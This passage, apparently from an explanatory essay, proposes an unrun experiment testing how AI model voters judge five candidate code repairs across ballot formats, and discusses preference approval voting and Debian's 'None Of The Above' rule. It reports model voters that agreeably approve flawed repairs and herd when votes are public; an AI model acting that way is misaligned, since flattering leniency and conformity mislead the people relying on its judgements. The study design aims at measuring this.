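The decisive test would give the same voters the same options on every type of ballot. None of the studies of model voters described so far did this with both unlimited approval and full rankings on a set of options where the bad ones were known. The design below is a proposal that nobody has run.

Each task would show a program with a known fault and five proposed repairs. Hidden tests would establish which repairs work, and the experimenter would plant flaws of varying severity in the others. The number of working repairs would vary from none to five, so that sometimes the right answer is to approve all five or none. No two repairs in a task would be the same. The voters would be several current models from different developers, without assigned roles.

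Every voter would judge each list on five ballots, each in a fresh conversation:

- a single choice
- approval of at most two repairs
- approval of any number
- all ten pairwise choices, each in both orders
- a full ranking

The instructions would always define an acceptable repair, in the same words, as one that fixes the fault and breaks nothing else. Only the voting instruction would change, as in Yan and colleagues' simulated Chicago referendum. The software would shuffle the repairs and their labels for every ballot, and voters would not see each other's votes. Each ballot would come in two versions, with and without a "none of these" choice. Smaller follow-up tests would add a role or make the votes public, one change at a time.

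Half of the unlimited approval ballots would ask voters to mark the repairs they reject. Let c₁ be the voter's criterion for accepting a repair when it marks approvals, and c₂ the criterion when it marks rejections. The average, (c₁ + c₂)/2, measures how readily the voter accepts repairs, with lower values meaning more readily. Half the difference, (c₂ − c₁)/2, measures its tendency to mark repairs regardless of what a mark means, which survey researchers call acquiescence. If the agreeable voter accepts 96% of good repairs and 75% of bad ones under both wordings, the average is −1.21 and acquiescence is zero. If it instead rejects 75% of good repairs and 96% of bad ones when asked to mark rejections, c₂ is +1.21, so the average is zero and acquiescence is 1.21.

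To compare the ballots, the experimenter would score each one on every pair of one good and one bad repair, giving 1 if the ballot favours the good repair, 0 if it favours the bad one and ½ if it treats them alike. With a d′ of 1.08 and a c of −1.21, the expected score is 60.5% on unlimited approval and about 78% on full rankings and pairwise choices. Rankings should therefore do much better if the voter's only problem is its cut-off.

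| Result | What it would support |
| --- | --- |
| Voters approve many bad repairs but rank good above bad in about 78% of pairs, whatever the list order | Rankings keep the lean out of the decision |
| Voters approve many bad repairs, and their rankings score near 50% or follow the list order | Rankings only hide the problem |
| Voters approve everything only when every repair works | Ties reflect good options |
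| Approving at most two picks working repairs as often as ranking does | A limit on approvals is enough |
| Voters approve bad repairs mainly when votes are public | Conformity |
| Voters approve bad repairs mainly when they have a role | The role instruction |
| Voters often rank a repair they rejected above one they approved | The ballot changes the preferences themselves |

Several of these results could occur together, and different models may well give different ones.

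The experiment could be small. Two hundred lists would give about 500 good and 500 bad repairs, enough to estimate the agreeable voter's c to within about 0.12 and its d′ to within about 0.23 (95% intervals). Judgements of repairs on the same list are not independent, so the real margins would be somewhat wider.

A control condition could test whether voters fill in ballots faithfully when no judgement is involved. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues already assign each model voter a true ranking, and their benchmark allows approval cut-offs other than the top half. If the prompt also stated the voter's cut-off, any approval below it would be an error in filling in the ballot rather than in judging the options.

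### A ranking with a line

A hybrid ballot could record both a voter's order and its cut-off. *Voting Systems That Combine Approval and Preference* (Brams and Sanver, 2006) has each voter rank all the options and draw a line below the last acceptable one. A ballot of A B | C means that the voter prefers A to B to C and accepts only A and B. With m options, there are m! rankings and m + 1 places for the line, so there are (m + 1)! possible ballots, or 24 with three options and 720 with five.

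The line restores the zero point, as a "none of these" choice ranked among the options would. A voter that finds nothing acceptable submits | A B C, and one that accepts everything submits A B C |. The order shows how well the voter tells good options from bad, and the position of the line shows how lenient it is. Ranking the options first might make a voter stricter or more lenient than an ordinary approval ballot would, so the proposed experiment should include the hybrid as a sixth format.

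Brams and Sanver suggest counting these ballots with a method called preference approval voting. If no more than one option has majority approval, the most approved option wins. If two or more do, the winner is whichever of them beats each of the others head to head, and if there is a cycle, approvals decide. If all three agents on the payment page approve all three causes, every cause has majority approval and B wins on the rankings, whereas an ordinary approval vote would tie.

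Kamwa's *On Two Voting systems that combine approval and preferences* shows that this rule is also Pareto optimal, meaning it never elects an option when every voter prefers the same alternative. Approval voting can fail this test, because if every voter prefers A to B but approves both, a tie-break can elect B.

Agreeableness can still change the winner. In one of Brams and Sanver's examples, three voters submit A B | C, B | A C and C | A B. Only B has majority approval, so B wins. If all three voters move their approval lines to the bottom, every option has majority approval and A wins, because it beats both rivals 2 to 1. Their rankings haven't changed, and only one voter really finds A acceptable.

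*Choosing by means of approval-preferential voting* (2014) objects that under this rule a slight majority preference can override overwhelming approval. Suppose two voters submit A B | C and one submits B C | A. All three approve B, but A wins because two of them prefer it. The objection is serious for human voters, but it has less force for models that approve too much, since their unanimous approval is weak evidence of an option's merit.

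Some organisations already put a similar line on real ballots. Under its constitution (2022), Debian, a volunteer project that develops a free operating system, lists "None Of The Above" with the candidates for project leader and repeats the election if that option wins. Debian also keeps votes and tallies secret until voting ends, which would prevent the kind of herding that Tian and colleagues observed. A group of agents could treat a win for "none of these" as an instruction to write new proposals.
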